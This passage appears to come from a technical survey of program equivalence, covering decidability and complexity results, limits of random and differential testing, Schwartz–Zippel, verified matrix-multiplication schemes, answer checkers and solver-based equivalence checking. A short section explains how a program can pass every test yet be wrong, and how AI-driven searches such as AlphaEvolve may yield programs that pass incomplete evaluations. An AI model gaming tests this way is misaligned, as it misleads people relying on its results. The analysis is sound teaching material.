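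Further restrictions make equivalence much easier to decide. If the stack can hold only one kind of symbol, apart from a marker at the bottom, it acts as a counter. In *Equivalence of Deterministic One-Counter Automata is NL-complete*, Böhm, Göller and Jančar (2013) proved that if two such automata are not equivalent, some string of polynomial length is accepted by one and not the other. Because the problem is in NL, it can be decided in polynomial time.

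A stricter notion of equivalence can also be easier to decide. Two machines are bisimilar if each can match every step the other takes and they remain bisimilar afterwards. Poças and colleagues point out that bisimilarity is decidable for context-free grammars, which describe the same sets of strings as pushdown automata, although whether two grammars describe the same set is undecidable. For deterministic grammars, they found an algorithm that takes at most exponential time. They used it to compare session types, which describe the order in which programs exchange messages. For these types it runs in polynomial time, which is fast enough for a compiler.

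For pushdown automata themselves, Sénizergues proved that bisimilarity is decidable if steps that read no input are deterministic. Jančar and Schmitz found the first upper bound on the problem's complexity. The bound grows like the Ackermann function, faster than the towers above, and matches a lower bound that was already known. A related problem is to decide whether a given pushdown system is bisimilar to any finite system. Göller and Parys (2026) proved in *Weak Bisimulation Finiteness of Pushdown Systems With Deterministic ε-Transitions Is 2-ExpTime-Complete* that doubly exponential time is sufficient for this and, in the worst case, necessary.

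### LOOP programs

Meyer and Ritchie, in *The complexity of loop programs*, studied a small language for computing with non-negative integers. A LOOP program can set a variable to 0, add 1 to it, or copy one variable to another. Its only other instruction, `loop x`, repeats a block of code n times, where n is the value of x when the loop begins. Changing x inside the block does not change the number of repetitions, so every LOOP program halts on every input. Testing two programs on one input after another would therefore eventually reveal any difference between them, and the remaining question is whether an algorithm can also confirm that they are equivalent.

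Tsichritzis (1970), in *The Equivalence Problem of Simple Programs*, proved that equivalence is decidable if no loop contains another, but undecidable if loops may be nested even one level deep.

Without nesting, the block inside a loop can only reset, copy and increment variables. After one round, each variable therefore holds either a constant or the earlier value of a single variable plus a constant. Since there are finitely many variables, tracing these copies back through many rounds leads either to a constant or into a cycle. For example, this loop has a cycle of length 2:

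```
half(n):   a = 0
           b = 0
           loop n:
               t = a
               a = b
               b = t
               b = b + 1
           return a
```

Each round swaps a and b and adds 1 to one of them, so a increases every second round and ends up as n/2, rounded down. Any unnested loop can be replaced by a formula of this kind, which uses addition, division by constants and remainders, but never multiplies two variables.

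Beck, in *Zur Entscheidbarkeit der funktionalen Äquivalenz*, translates such programs into Presburger arithmetic, the theory of whole numbers with addition but no multiplication of variables. For example, "a is the output of `half` on n" becomes "n = a + a or n = a + a + 1". The claim that two programs are equivalent becomes the statement that their formulas give the same output for every input. Mojżesz Presburger's procedure, published in 1930, decides whether any such statement is true. Beck showed that the method still works if the language also has an instruction that subtracts 1 and leaves 0 unchanged.

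Hunt, Constable and Sahni (1980), in *On the Computational Complexity of Program Scheme Equivalence*, describe the equivalence problem for unnested LOOP programs as NP-complete. In today's terms, inequivalence is NP-complete and equivalence is coNP-complete. A problem is in NP if every yes answer has short evidence that one can check quickly, and in coNP if every no answer does. Here the evidence is a counterexample to equivalence, an input on which the two programs give different outputs.

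A program with one loop inside another can multiply, so it can test whether given inputs satisfy a Diophantine equation, a polynomial equation in whole numbers. The program below tests x² = 61(y + 1)² + 1.

```
pell(x, y):   y = y + 1
              p = 0
              loop x:
                  loop x: p = p + 1
              q = 1
              loop y:
                  loop y: q = q + 61
              d = p
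              loop q: d = pred(d)
              e = q
              loop p: e = pred(e)
              r = 0
              loop d: r = 1
              loop e: r = 1
              return r
```

Here `q = q + 61` stands for 61 increments, and `r = 1` for a reset followed by an increment. `pred(d)` returns d − 1, or 0 if d is already 0, and needs one unnested loop:

```
pred(d):   old = 0
           new = 0
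           loop d:
               old = new
               new = new + 1
           return old
```

The first two double loops make p equal to x² and q equal to 61(y + 1)² + 1, using the new value of y. Then d becomes p − q and e becomes q − p, with 0 in place of any negative result. Both are 0 exactly when p = q, so `pell` returns 0 if the equation holds and 1 otherwise. This makes `pell` equivalent to a program that always returns 1 if and only if the equation has no solution. The equation does have solutions, but the smallest is x = 1,766,319,049 and y = 226,153,979, so ordinary testing would probably miss it.

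The same construction works for every polynomial equation. One moves the negative terms to the other side and computes longer products one multiplication at a time, so the nesting never gets deeper. If equivalence were decidable for these programs, one could decide whether any Diophantine equation has a solution. Yuri Matiyasevich proved in 1970 that no algorithm can do this, which settled David Hilbert's tenth problem, posed in 1900. Mathematicians have methods for a single quadratic equation such as the one in `pell`, but the question is undecidable for systems of quadratic equations, as *Linear Loop Synthesis for Quadratic Invariants* (2023) notes.

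Nesting affects decidability only because it makes multiplication possible. Beck proved that equivalence is also undecidable without nested loops if the language has one instruction that subtracts 1 and another that adds two variables. With the addition instruction, a single loop that repeats `z = z + y` can multiply. The loop in `sum_loop`, which repeats `total = total + i`, needs either this instruction or a nested loop.

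Whether equivalence is decidable depends on the language, not on the functions its programs compute. Beck shows this with an artificial example. An algorithm goes through all LOOP programs in order of length and runs each against every earlier one, alternating among the comparisons. When a program turns out to differ from all earlier programs, it receives the next free number, so exactly one program for each function is ever numbered. The numbers are then the programs of a new language, in which running 12 means running the LOOP program numbered 12. This language computes every function that LOOP programs can compute, and two of its programs are equivalent only if they are the same number. It can't be used to decide whether LOOP programs are equivalent, because no algorithm can find the right number for every LOOP program.

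### Program schemes and Kleene algebra with tests

A program scheme keeps a program's control flow but leaves its basic operations uninterpreted, so they could be anything. The following two schemes apply an unknown operation f and repeat it while an unknown test p is true.

```
x = f(x)                 repeat:
while p(x): x = f(x)         x = f(x)
                         until p(x) is false
```

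Two schemes are equivalent if they behave the same for every choice of operations and tests, as these two do, so a checker for schemes is sound for real programs. It is not complete, because it cannot use facts about particular operations. For example, it cannot prove that adding 1 and then subtracting 1 changes nothing, because it treats the two operations as unknown functions f and g. For the same reason, no scheme checker can prove `sum_loop` and `sum_formula` equivalent.

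Even when the operations are left open, equivalence is undecidable for schemes with two variables. For schemes with one variable, Hunt and colleagues again give an NP-completeness result, which in today's terms applies to inequivalence. They also found a polynomial-time method for a subclass they call strongly free schemes. A scheme is free if every path through its code would be followed under some choice of operations. Equivalence is also decidable for schemes with any number of variables if each instruction lies on at most one loop. The last step of the proof again uses Presburger arithmetic.

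Kleene algebra with tests goes a step further and hides the variables too. Its programs consist of actions such as p and q, which may change the state in unknown ways, and tests such as b, which only inspect it. The product p·q means "do p, then q", the sum p + q means "do either", and p* means "repeat p any number of times, including zero". A test lets execution continue only if it is true. The usual control structures then become formulas:

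if b then p else q  =  b·p + ¬b·q

while b do p  =  (b·p)*·¬b

An optimiser can calculate with these formulas. Suppose a program runs `while b do p` and then `if b then q`. The second part is redundant because b is false when the loop ends, and the algebra confirms it:

(b·p)*·¬b·(b·q + ¬b)  =  (b·p)*·(¬b·b·q + ¬b·¬b)  =  (b·p)*·¬b

The term ¬b·b·q disappears because b cannot be both false and true. The general decision procedure translates both formulas into finite automata and compares them. Deciding equivalence in the full algebra is PSPACE-complete, as it is for nondeterministic automata. In ordinary code with `if` and `while`, tests determine which branch runs, so the automata are deterministic. Guarded Kleene algebra with tests, the fragment that contains only such code, has an almost linear equivalence algorithm based on the merging method if the number of tests is fixed.

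Adding one more operator can make equivalence undecidable. *Undecidability of the Emptiness Problem of Deterministic Propositional While Programs* (2025) adds a "graph loop", which lets execution continue only if a given program can return to the state it started from. With this operator, no algorithm can decide whether a program has any successful run, so none can decide whether it is equivalent to the program that always fails.

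### Network programs with a stack

NetKAT is a version of this algebra for computer networks. Its actions set a field in a data packet's header to a constant, and its tests compare a field with a constant. One field records which switch the packet is at. Some packet can get from switch 1 to switch 2 exactly when the program for the whole network, restricted to packets that start at switch 1 and end at switch 2, is not equivalent to a program that drops every packet. Equivalence is decidable because the fields have finitely many possible values.

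Real packets can also carry lists of any length, such as the remaining stops on a route. *StacKAT* (Jacobs, Foster and colleagues, 2025) therefore adds a stack with two operations. The operation push(v) puts v on top of the stack, and pop(v) removes the top value if it is v and otherwise drops the packet. The program push(a)*·pop(a)* pushes any number of a's and then pops any number. It is equivalent to push(a)* + pop(a)*, which either only pushes or only pops, because each pop cancels an earlier push until only pushes or only pops remain. It is not equivalent to the program that pushes and pops only in twos, because that program can never remove exactly one a.

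If a program uses only the stack and no header fields, the decision procedure works as follows.

1. It builds a nondeterministic finite automaton for all sequences of pushes and pops that the program can perform.
2. Wherever the automaton can push a value and then pop the same value, the procedure adds a shortcut that skips both operations. It repeats this until it finds no new shortcut.
3. It discards every sequence that still has a push before a pop. Each remaining sequence lists the values to remove and then the values to add.
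4. It allows for pop(v)·push(v), which leaves the stack unchanged but works only if v is on top. A program that either does nothing or performs these two operations is equivalent to one that always does nothing, although their sequences differ. The procedure therefore inserts such pairs in the middle of every sequence in all possible ways.
5. It checks whether the two programs now have the same set of sequences.

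Step 4 creates a difficulty because an ordinary finite automaton cannot match an arbitrary number of pops with the same number of pushes. Jacobs and colleagues solve this by reading each sequence from the middle outwards, which pairs the last pop with the first push, the second-last pop with the second push, and so on. The inserted pairs then come at the start, where a finite automaton can recognise them one by one. When the programs differ, the procedure also produces a pair of input and output packets that only one of them allows.

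For programs without header fields, equivalence is PSPACE-complete. With fields, the procedure repeats the comparison for every combination of initial and final field values, and the problem becomes EXPSPACE-complete, so deciding equivalence can require exponential memory. In tests of the prototype, running time grew exponentially with the number of independent fields.

StacKAT programs can choose freely between actions, just like the pushdown automata for which equivalence is undecidable. But a pushdown automaton reads its input from a separate string, while a StacKAT program has only the packet. Equivalence becomes undecidable if StacKAT programs are given a separate input or a second stack, even a write-only stack. The method therefore could not cover a network that reads routes from one stack and logs each stop on another.

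### Formulas without loops

Even programs that consist of a single formula can have an undecidable equivalence problem. Two polynomials are equivalent exactly when they have the same coefficients after expansion. But suppose that subtraction stops at zero, so that 3 − 5 gives 0, as it does for LOOP programs. Beck proved that equivalence is then undecidable for formulas built from addition, multiplication and this kind of subtraction. The formula

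1 − ((p − q) + (q − p))

is 1 where p = q and 0 everywhere else. It is therefore equivalent to the constant 0 exactly when the Diophantine equation p = q has no solution.

Richardson's theorem is a similar result for real numbers. Daniel Richardson proved in 1968 that no algorithm can decide whether an expression in one real variable is zero everywhere, if the expression may contain rational numbers, π, addition, multiplication, and the sine, exponential and absolute value functions. B. F. Caviness later used Matiyasevich's theorem to show that the result holds even without the exponential function.

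With several variables, the proof idea is fairly short. Let f be a polynomial in x₁ to xₘ with whole-number coefficients, and let

G = f² + K × (sin²(πx₁) + … + sin²(πxₘ)) − ¼

where K is another polynomial. The sine terms are all zero exactly when every variable is a whole number, so G is −¼ at any whole-number solution of f = 0. If no such solution exists, f² is at least 1 at all whole numbers. It may still fall to 0 between them, but one can choose K so large that the sine terms make up for this and G is never negative. The expression |G| − G is zero wherever G is not negative and positive elsewhere. It is therefore zero everywhere exactly when f = 0 has no whole-number solution. Richardson's theorem also needs a way to encode all the variables in one.

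The sine function is needed here because it can be used to define the whole numbers. Without it, equality is decidable for expressions built from polynomials and absolute values, because Alfred Tarski's method decides all statements about addition, multiplication and order of the real numbers. The theorem also applies only to exact real numbers. Loop-free programs on 64-bit numbers have finitely many inputs, so their equivalence is decidable, though deciding it often takes a lot of computation.

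The table lists the classes in the order of this section. Costs refer to deciding equivalence, not its complement.

| Class of programs | Equivalence | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic finite automata | decidable | almost linear time |
| Nondeterministic finite automata | decidable | PSPACE-complete |
| Pushdown automata | undecidable | – |
| Deterministic pushdown automata | decidable | P-hard, at most TOWER |
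| Deterministic one-counter automata | decidable | NL-complete |
| LOOP programs without nested loops | decidable | coNP-complete |
| LOOP programs with one level of nesting | undecidable | – |
| Unnested LOOP programs that can also subtract 1 and add two variables | undecidable | – |
| Program schemes with one variable | decidable | coNP-complete |
| Strongly free schemes with one variable | decidable | polynomial time |
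| Program schemes with two or more variables | undecidable | – |
| Kleene algebra with tests | decidable | PSPACE-complete |
| Guarded Kleene algebra with tests | decidable | almost linear time for a fixed number of tests |
| StacKAT without header fields | decidable | PSPACE-complete |
| StacKAT | decidable | EXPSPACE-complete |
| StacKAT with a second stack | undecidable | – |
| Whole-number formulas with +, × and subtraction that stops at zero | undecidable | – |
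| Real expressions with π, sine and absolute value | undecidable | – |

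## What running both programs on test inputs can establish

People use differential testing to compare programs outside the restricted languages, and often within them too. They run both programs on the same inputs and compare the outputs. A single disagreement proves that the programs are not equivalent, but matching outputs establish nothing about untried inputs unless the tester knows something more about the programs or how the test inputs were chosen.

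### Passing every test and failing elsewhere

For any total program P and any finite list of tests, this program passes all the tests and is wrong on every other input:

```
impostor(x):   if x is in the list of tests: return P(x)
               otherwise:                    return P(x) + 1
```

A longer list only makes `impostor` longer, so no finite test set separates P from all other programs. A wrong program need not contain the list either. The formula

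n(n + 1)/2 + n(n − 1)(n − 2)…(n − 99)

matches `sum_formula` for every n from 0 to 99, because one of the factors is then 0, and it is wrong from n = 100 onwards.

### Finite test sets that suffice

Some test sets can settle whether two programs compute the same function if both programs belong to a known, restricted class. Suppose both compute polynomials of degree at most d in one variable. If they agree at d + 1 different points, they are equal everywhere, because their difference is also a polynomial of degree at most d, and such a polynomial has at most d roots unless it is zero.

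`sum_formula` computes a polynomial of degree 2. So does `sum_loop`, because summing a polynomial of degree 1 from 1 to n always gives a polynomial of degree 2. Both return 0, 1 and 3 for n = 0, 1 and 2, and these three tests prove them equivalent for every n. The wrong formula above has degree 100, so ruling it out takes 101 tests. `sum_late` does not compute a polynomial, so passing tests at 1, 2 and 3 does not prove it equivalent to `sum_formula`. Someone therefore has to establish the class and the degree from the code before the tests can prove equivalence.

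If both programs compute polynomials whose coefficients are non-negative whole numbers, two tests are enough, whatever the degree. A program's output on 1 is the sum s of its coefficients, so no coefficient is larger than s. Its output on s + 1, written in base s + 1, therefore has the coefficients as its digits. For 2x³ + 3x, the outputs are 5 and 450, and 450 in base 6 is 2030.

Deterministic finite automata also have sufficient test sets. If two automata with m and n states differ, they differ on some string of at most m + n − 2 characters. To prove this, we can group the m + n states of both automata by which strings of at most k characters they accept. For k = 0 there are at most two groups, the accepting states and the rejecting ones. Raising k by 1 either splits a group or changes nothing, and once a step splits no group, no later step splits one. There can't be more groups than states,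 so the splitting ends by k = m + n − 2. If the two start states are still in the same group then, the automata are equivalent.

Some pairs need strings of this length. Suppose one automaton has two states and accepts strings of odd length, and another has three states and accepts strings whose length leaves remainder 1 when divided by 3. They agree on lengths 0, 1 and 2 and first differ at length 3, which is 2 + 3 − 2. For two automata with 1,000 states each and an alphabet of two characters, testing up to the bound takes about 2¹⁹⁹⁹ strings. The merging algorithm needs at most 1,999 merges for the same pair because it has access to their states.

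### How much random tests show

For most programs nobody knows a sufficient test set, so testers use random inputs. Suppose someone draws k inputs independently from a fixed distribution and the programs agree on all of them. If the programs differ on a fraction p of inputs drawn this way, the chance of k agreements in a row is

(1 − p)ᵏ ≤ e^(−pk)

If p is larger than ε, this chance is below e^(−εk), which is at most δ when

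k ≥ ln(1/δ) / ε

For ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.01, that comes to about 4,605 tests. If the programs agree on all of them, one can say with 99% confidence that they differ on at most one input in a thousand. The number of tests does not depend on the length of the programs or the number of possible inputs. Lowering δ to 0.000001 raises it to only about 13,816, but making ε ten times smaller multiplies it by ten.

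The 99% means that a pair of programs differing on more than 0.1% of inputs would pass at most 1% of the time. It is not the probability that a pair that passes differs on at most 0.1% of inputs. For example, suppose only one candidate in a hundred is correct and the others differ from the reference on slightly more than 0.1% of inputs. Then about half of the candidates that pass are wrong.

The bound also applies only to inputs drawn the same way as the tests. If no input is more than c times as likely in use as in testing, the programs differ on at most a fraction cε of the inputs in use. No such c exists for GPT-5.5's version of ReLU, because its tests never included a negative number.

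If two programs differ on only one of 2⁶⁴ inputs, a billion uniform random tests have about a one in 18 billion chance of finding the difference. A 99% chance requires about 4.6 × 2⁶⁴ random tests, which is more than trying every input once. The difference may never matter if the inputs in real use are also random, but an attacker who knows the bad input can supply it. Zero and the largest integer are rare in random samples but common in real use, so testers usually add them by hand. A logic solver can instead find a differing input by analyzing the code.

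### Programs chosen because they passed

The calculation assumes that the program was chosen independently of the tests. Suppose someone writes N candidates, then draws k tests and keeps whatever passes. Each candidate that differs on more than a fraction ε of inputs passes with probability at most e^(−εk), so the chance that any of them passes is at most Ne^(−εk). Keeping this chance to at most δ takes ln(N/δ)/ε tests. For a million candidates and the same ε and δ as before, that is about 18,421 tests, four times as many as for one candidate.

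An author who has seen the tests can write `impostor`, so N must then count every program the author could have written. There are fewer than 2ᵇ⁺¹ programs of at most b bits. For programs of up to 1,000 bytes, the formula gives about 5.55 million tests. The guarantee then holds even if the author knew all the tests, because a program of that length is too short to store so many answers.

Drawing new tests after the program is final takes far less work, because 4,605 are then enough again. Those tests no longer count as new once their results guide another round of changes.

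Automated search goes through many such rounds. In AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, language models repeatedly rewrite programs, and each new version is run on test cases of increasing difficulty, which *AlphaEvolve* describes as a way to discard weak candidates early. tianpan.co's *AlphaEvolve's Architecture* (2026) warns that if the evaluation misses edge cases, such a search will produce programs that fail outside the cases it covers. The blog post offers no measurements, but the argument about `impostor` supports the warning, and programs for graphics chips have failed in this way.

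### Random tests for polynomials

Random testing is much stronger for programs that only add, subtract and multiply, because two different polynomials cannot agree almost everywhere. The Schwartz–Zippel lemma makes this precise. Let f be a polynomial in any number of variables that is not the zero polynomial, and let d be its total degree, the largest sum of exponents in any term. If each variable independently takes a random value from a finite set S of numbers, then

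probability that f = 0  ≤  d / |S|

To compare two programs, take f to be the difference between their polynomials.

The proof adds one variable at a time. With one variable, f has at most d roots, so at most d of the |S| values give 0. With more variables, let xⁱ be the highest power of the first variable x in f. Its coefficient g is a non-zero polynomial in the other variables, with degree at most d − i. By the bound for one fewer variable, random values make g zero with probability at most (d − i)/|S|. If they don't, f becomes a polynomial in x of degree i, and a random x makes it zero with probability at most i/|S|. The two bounds add up to d/|S|.

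The Mandelbrot program mentioned earlier replaced 2xy with (x + y)² − x² − y². Suppose the programmer had forgotten the last square and written (x + y)² − x² − y. The difference from 2xy is y² − y, or y(y − 1), which is 0 only when y is 0 or 1. Tests that use only the values 0 and 1 would all pass. If x and y are random whole numbers from 0 to 999,999, the chance that one test misses the error is two in a million, which is exactly the lemma's bound, and the chance that two tests both miss it is four in a trillion.

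Expanding both polynomials and comparing coefficients would show for certain whether they are equal, but it can take too long. The product (x₁ + y₁)(x₂ + y₂)…(x₁₀₀ + y₁₀₀) has 2¹⁰⁰ terms when expanded, while evaluating it at one point takes 100 additions and 99 multiplications.

The lemma holds for whole numbers, fractions, real numbers and arithmetic modulo a prime, but not for ordinary 64-bit integers, which wrap around at 2⁶⁴. With these integers, 2⁶³ × x has degree 1 but is 0 for every even x, or half of all inputs. A single `if` can also make the lemma inapplicable, as in `impostor`.

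### Matrix multiplication as a list of equations

For small matrix multiplication schemes, comparing coefficients is fast and leaves no doubt. The product C of two 2×2 matrices A and B has four entries, each a sum of two products. For example, c₁₁ = a₁₁b₁₁ + a₁₂b₂₁. The obvious program therefore uses eight multiplications. Volker Strassen found a way to use seven in 1969, given here as in Perminov (2026), in *So Many Ways to Multiply 3×3 Matrices*:

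```
m1 = (a11 + a22) * (b11 + b22)        c11 = m1 + m4 - m5 + m7
m2 = (a21 + a22) * b11                c12 = m3 + m5
m3 = a11 * (b12 - b22)                c21 = m2 + m4
m4 = a22 * (b21 - b11)                c22 = m1 - m2 + m3 + m6
m5 = (a11 + a12) * b22
m6 = (a21 - a11) * (b11 + b12)
m7 = (a12 - a22) * (b21 + b22)
```

To check c₁₁, expand the four products it uses and add up the coefficients of each term:

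| | a₁₁b₁₁ | a₁₁b₂₂ | a₁₂b₂₁ | a₁₂b₂₂ | a₂₂b₁₁ | a₂₂b₂₁ | a₂₂b₂₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| m1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| m4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| −m5 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| m7 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Sum | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only a₁₁b₁₁ and a₁₂b₂₁ remain, as they should. The other nine products of an entry of A and an entry of B do not occur in any row, so their sums are 0. With 16 such products and four outputs, there are 64 sums to check. In general, for each choice of entries a, b and c, a scheme with r multiplications must satisfy

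u₁v₁w₁ + u₂v₂w₂ + … + uᵣvᵣwᵣ  =  1 if ab is a term of c, and 0 otherwise

where uₗ is the coefficient of a in the left factor of the l-th multiplication, vₗ is the coefficient of b in the right factor, and wₗ is the coefficient of the l-th product in c. These are the Brent equations. A scheme is correct exactly when it satisfies all of them.

Running the scheme on test inputs can accomplish the same check. If A and B each contain a single 1, at entries a and b, and are 0 elsewhere, the four entries of the output are the coefficients of the product ab in those entries. Sixteen runs therefore check all 64 equations and prove the scheme correct for every pair of matrices. They suffice because every multiplication in the scheme multiplies a sum of entries of A by a sum of entries of B.

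The scheme never swaps the order of the factors in a product, so the entries can themselves be matrices. Multiplying two 4×4 matrices, each split into four 2×2 blocks, takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications instead of 64. Applied recursively to n×n matrices, the scheme needs about n^2.807 multiplications, compared with n³ for the obvious program.

### Schemes found by AI search

A scheme for multiplying n×n matrices must satisfy n⁶ equations, which is 729 for 3×3 and 4,096 for 4×4. A computer can check them all in exact arithmetic, however the scheme was found. *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning* (Fawzi, Balog and colleagues, 2022) describes AlphaTensor, a system that searches for schemes by playing a game with this check built in. The game starts with a three-dimensional table of the 0s and 1s that the equations require. Each move chooses one multiplication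 and subtracts its contribution from the table. When the table contains only zeros, the chosen multiplications satisfy every equation, so AlphaTensor cannot win with an incorrect scheme. The game allows only coefficients from a small fixed set, such as the integers from −2 to 2, which avoids rounding.

AlphaTensor found a scheme for multiplying 4×4 matrices with 47 multiplications, two fewer than Strassen's method, but it works only modulo 2, where only remainders after division by 2 matter and a coefficient of 2 counts as 0. Any valid scheme with whole-number coefficients also works modulo 2, but a scheme that works modulo 2 may not work for whole numbers. Perminov uses this to explain why 23 multiplications are optimal for 3×3 schemes with whole-number coefficients. Another group had proved that no scheme with fewer multiplications works modulo 2, and any whole-number scheme with fewer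 would also work modulo 2.

AlphaEvolve found a scheme with 48 multiplications for 4×4 matrices of complex numbers by using language models to improve a program that searches for schemes numerically. The evaluation rounded each coefficient to a whole number or a half so that the result would be exact. Selecting programs by their test scores is harmless here because a flawed search program may find nothing useful, but it cannot make a wrong scheme satisfy the equations.

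Later work removed the need for complex numbers, beginning with *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (2025). The version in *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice* (2026) works in any number system that contains ½ and needs 204 other operations. For larger and rectangular matrices, Perminov examined 680 formats up to 16×16 in *Meta Flip Graph meets Serendipitous Product* (2026) and reduced the number of multiplications for 207 of them. For the 3×3 case, a public collection now contains 62,029 different schemes with 23 multiplications and a script that checks them.

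A matrix multiplication program can contain errors even when its coefficients are correct. Sidebottom (2026), in *A 55-Addition Rank-23 Scheme for 3×3 Matrix Multiplication via Exact Two-Sided Minimization*, checked both the coefficients and the code for a scheme with 23 multiplications and a record low of 55 additions. Exact integer arithmetic confirmed all 729 equations the coefficients must satisfy, and a proof checked in Lean showed that the sequence of operations gives the right product even when the entries are themselves matrices. Sidebottom also compared the finished program's output with that of the ordinary triple loop on 500,000 random integer inputs, which could have exposed a typing error in the code.

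None of this covers rounding. In Strassen's scheme, c₁₂ is a₁₁(b₁₂ − b₂₂) + (a₁₁ + a₁₂)b₂₂. If a₁₁ = 1, a₁₂ = 0, b₁₂ = 1 and b₂₂ = 10¹⁶, the correct value is 1, and the ordinary method returns it. In standard double precision, 1 − 10¹⁶ rounds to −10¹⁶, so Strassen's scheme returns 0.

### Checking each answer instead of the program

A user who only needs particular outputs to be correct can check each one as the program produces it. Rūsiņš Mārtiņš Freivalds devised such a test for matrix multiplication. Given n×n matrices A, B and a claimed product C, the test chooses a random column r of 0s and 1s and compares A(Br) with Cr. This takes three multiplications of a matrix by a column, or about 3n² steps, without computing AB.

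If C is correct, the two results always match. If it is wrong, they differ with a probability of at least ½. To see why, let D = AB − C and pick an entry of D that is not 0. Once all the other entries of r are fixed, the entry of r that multiplies this one can be 0 or 1, and at most one of these choices makes that row of Dr equal to 0. For example, take

```
A = 1 2      B = 5 6      C = 19 22
    3 4          7 8          43 51
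```

The last entry of C should be 50. The error shows up with the columns (0, 1) and (1, 1) but not with (0, 0) or (1, 0).

Twenty independent rounds miss an error with probability below one in a million. For 1,000×1,000 matrices, those rounds take about 60 million steps, while the ordinary method needs a billion multiplications. Choosing the entries of r from a million values achieves the same bound in one round, by the Schwartz–Zippel lemma with d = 1. According to OpenAI's proof of November 2026, described in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026), multiplying large matrices takes about n^2.25 operations and no fewer. For large enough matrices, Freivalds' test therefore takes fewer operations than recomputing the product by any arithmetic method.

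Sorting has a fast check too. One pass confirms that the output y₁, …, yₙ is in order. To confirm that it contains the same numbers as the input x₁, …, xₙ, compare

(z − x₁)(z − x₂)…(z − xₙ)  and  (z − y₁)(z − y₂)…(z − yₙ)

at a random z. For a million 32-bit numbers, with arithmetic modulo a prime near 10¹⁸, the comparison misses an error with a probability of at most about one in a trillion.

If the fast program's output fails a check, or the program exceeds a time limit, the system can run the slow reference program instead. The system then returns a correct output on every input, apart from the small chance that a check misses an error, without anyone having to prove the two programs equivalent. A check can also accept several correct outputs, such as any of the divisors that the specification in the first section allows. But passing a check on one input gives no assurance about the next,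 and a fast program that often fails saves no time.

Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan turned the idea into a general theory in *Designing Programs That Check Their Work* (1989). Their program checker receives a program P that always halts and an input x, and may also run P on other inputs. If P is correct on every input, the checker must accept with probability at least 1 − 2⁻ᵏ, for any k the user chooses. If P is wrong on x, the checker must report a bug with at least that probability. If P is right on x but wrong elsewhere, the checker may give either verdict. The University of Washington's complexity theory course, *CSE 531*, presents this kind of check as a weaker alternative to verifying the whole program.

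Running P on other inputs helps check an answer that is only yes or no. Suppose P decides whether two networks G and H are the same apart from the names of their points. If P returns yes, the checker runs P on further inputs to match the points one at a time, then verifies the finished matching without P. If P returns no, the checker secretly picks G or H at random, shuffles the names of its points, and runs P on the shuffled network and G. If G and H differ, a correct P returns yes exactly when the checker picked G. If they are the same, the shuffled network is equally likely to have come from either one, so P returns the expected answer only half the time. After 20 rounds of this test, the probability of missing a wrong "no" is below one in a million.

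## Checking programs without unbounded loops with logic solvers

A logic solver can find a single input, among 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, on which two programs differ, or prove that no such input exists. It analyzes a formula derived from the code instead of testing sample inputs. The formula must be finite, so the method suits programs that have no loops or whose loops never exceed a fixed number of iterations.

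The two programs below average two unsigned bytes, which are whole numbers from 0 to 255, and round down.

```
avg_sum(a, b):    return (a + b) >> 1
avg_bits(a, b):   return (a AND b) + ((a XOR b) >> 1)
```

Here `>> 1` moves a number's binary digits one place to the right, which halves it and drops any remainder. AND gives a 1 wherever both numbers have a 1, and XOR gives a 1 wherever exactly one of them does. In each binary column, the two digits add up to twice their AND plus their XOR, so a + b = 2(a AND b) + (a XOR b). Halving both sides shows that the programs are equivalent if numbers can be any size.

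`avg_sum` and `avg_bits` are not equivalent in 8-bit arithmetic, where sums wrap around at 256. For a = 200 and b = 100, the sum 300 becomes 44, so `avg_sum` returns 22, while `avg_bits` returns 64 + 86 = 150, the correct average. The programs disagree on every pair whose sum is above 255, which is 32,640 of the 65,536 possible pairs.

### From two programs to one formula

To compare the programs with a solver, one proceeds as follows.

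1. Run both programs on variables instead of numbers, which is symbolic execution. Each byte becomes eight unknown binary digits, from a₀ (the lowest) to a₇, and each output becomes a formula in these digits. At an `if`, follow both branches and combine the results into "r if the condition holds, otherwise s".
2. Assert that the two outputs differ in at least one digit.
3. Translate the arithmetic into Boolean logic, a step known as bit-blasting. A shift only changes the position of each digit. Addition works column by column, as on paper. If cᵢ is the carry into column i, the sum's digit there is aᵢ XOR bᵢ XOR cᵢ, and the next carry is cᵢ₊₁ = (aᵢ AND bᵢ) OR (cᵢ AND (aᵢ XOR bᵢ)).
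4. Give the result to a SAT solver, a program that searches for values that make a Boolean formula true. Any such values are a counterexample. If the solver proves that there are none, the programs are equivalent.

An SMT solver, such as Z3, takes formulas about numbers, bit strings and arrays, and can carry out the last two steps itself.

The highest digit of `avg_sum` is always 0, because the shift moves a 0 into it. The highest digit of `avg_bits` is c₈, the carry out of a + b. All the other digits agree, so any pair with a carry is a solution, such as 200 and 100. If `avg_sum` used nine bits for the sum, the formula would have no solution, which would prove the programs equivalent on all 65,536 pairs.

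### When overflow is undefined

Compilers need refinement rather than equivalence, and the difference determines whether one average may replace the other. LLVM has a form of addition, `add nuw` ("no unsigned wrap"), for sums that should never overflow. If one does, the result is poison, an undefined value, and further arithmetic on poison gives poison. *LLVM Translation Validation Automated with Large Language Models and Lean* (Liao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) defines refinement by three rules that must hold for every input.

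| What the original does | What the replacement may do |
|---|---|
| triggers immediate undefined behaviour, such as division by zero | anything |
| returns poison | return anything, but not trigger immediate undefined behaviour |
| returns a defined value | only return the same value |

If `avg_sum` uses `add nuw`, it returns poison for 200 and 100, so `avg_bits` may return 150. The programs agree on pairs that don't overflow. `avg_bits` therefore refines `avg_sum`. Replacing `avg_bits` with `avg_sum` is incorrect because it turns a defined 150 into poison. With ordinary wrapping addition, neither program refines the other.

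The solver can check this with a small change to the formula. To check whether `avg_bits` can replace `avg_sum`, it looks for a pair with c₈ = 0 on which the outputs differ, and finds none. To check the reverse replacement, it looks for a pair on which `avg_sum` returns poison but `avg_bits` doesn't, and any pair with c₈ = 1 meets that condition.

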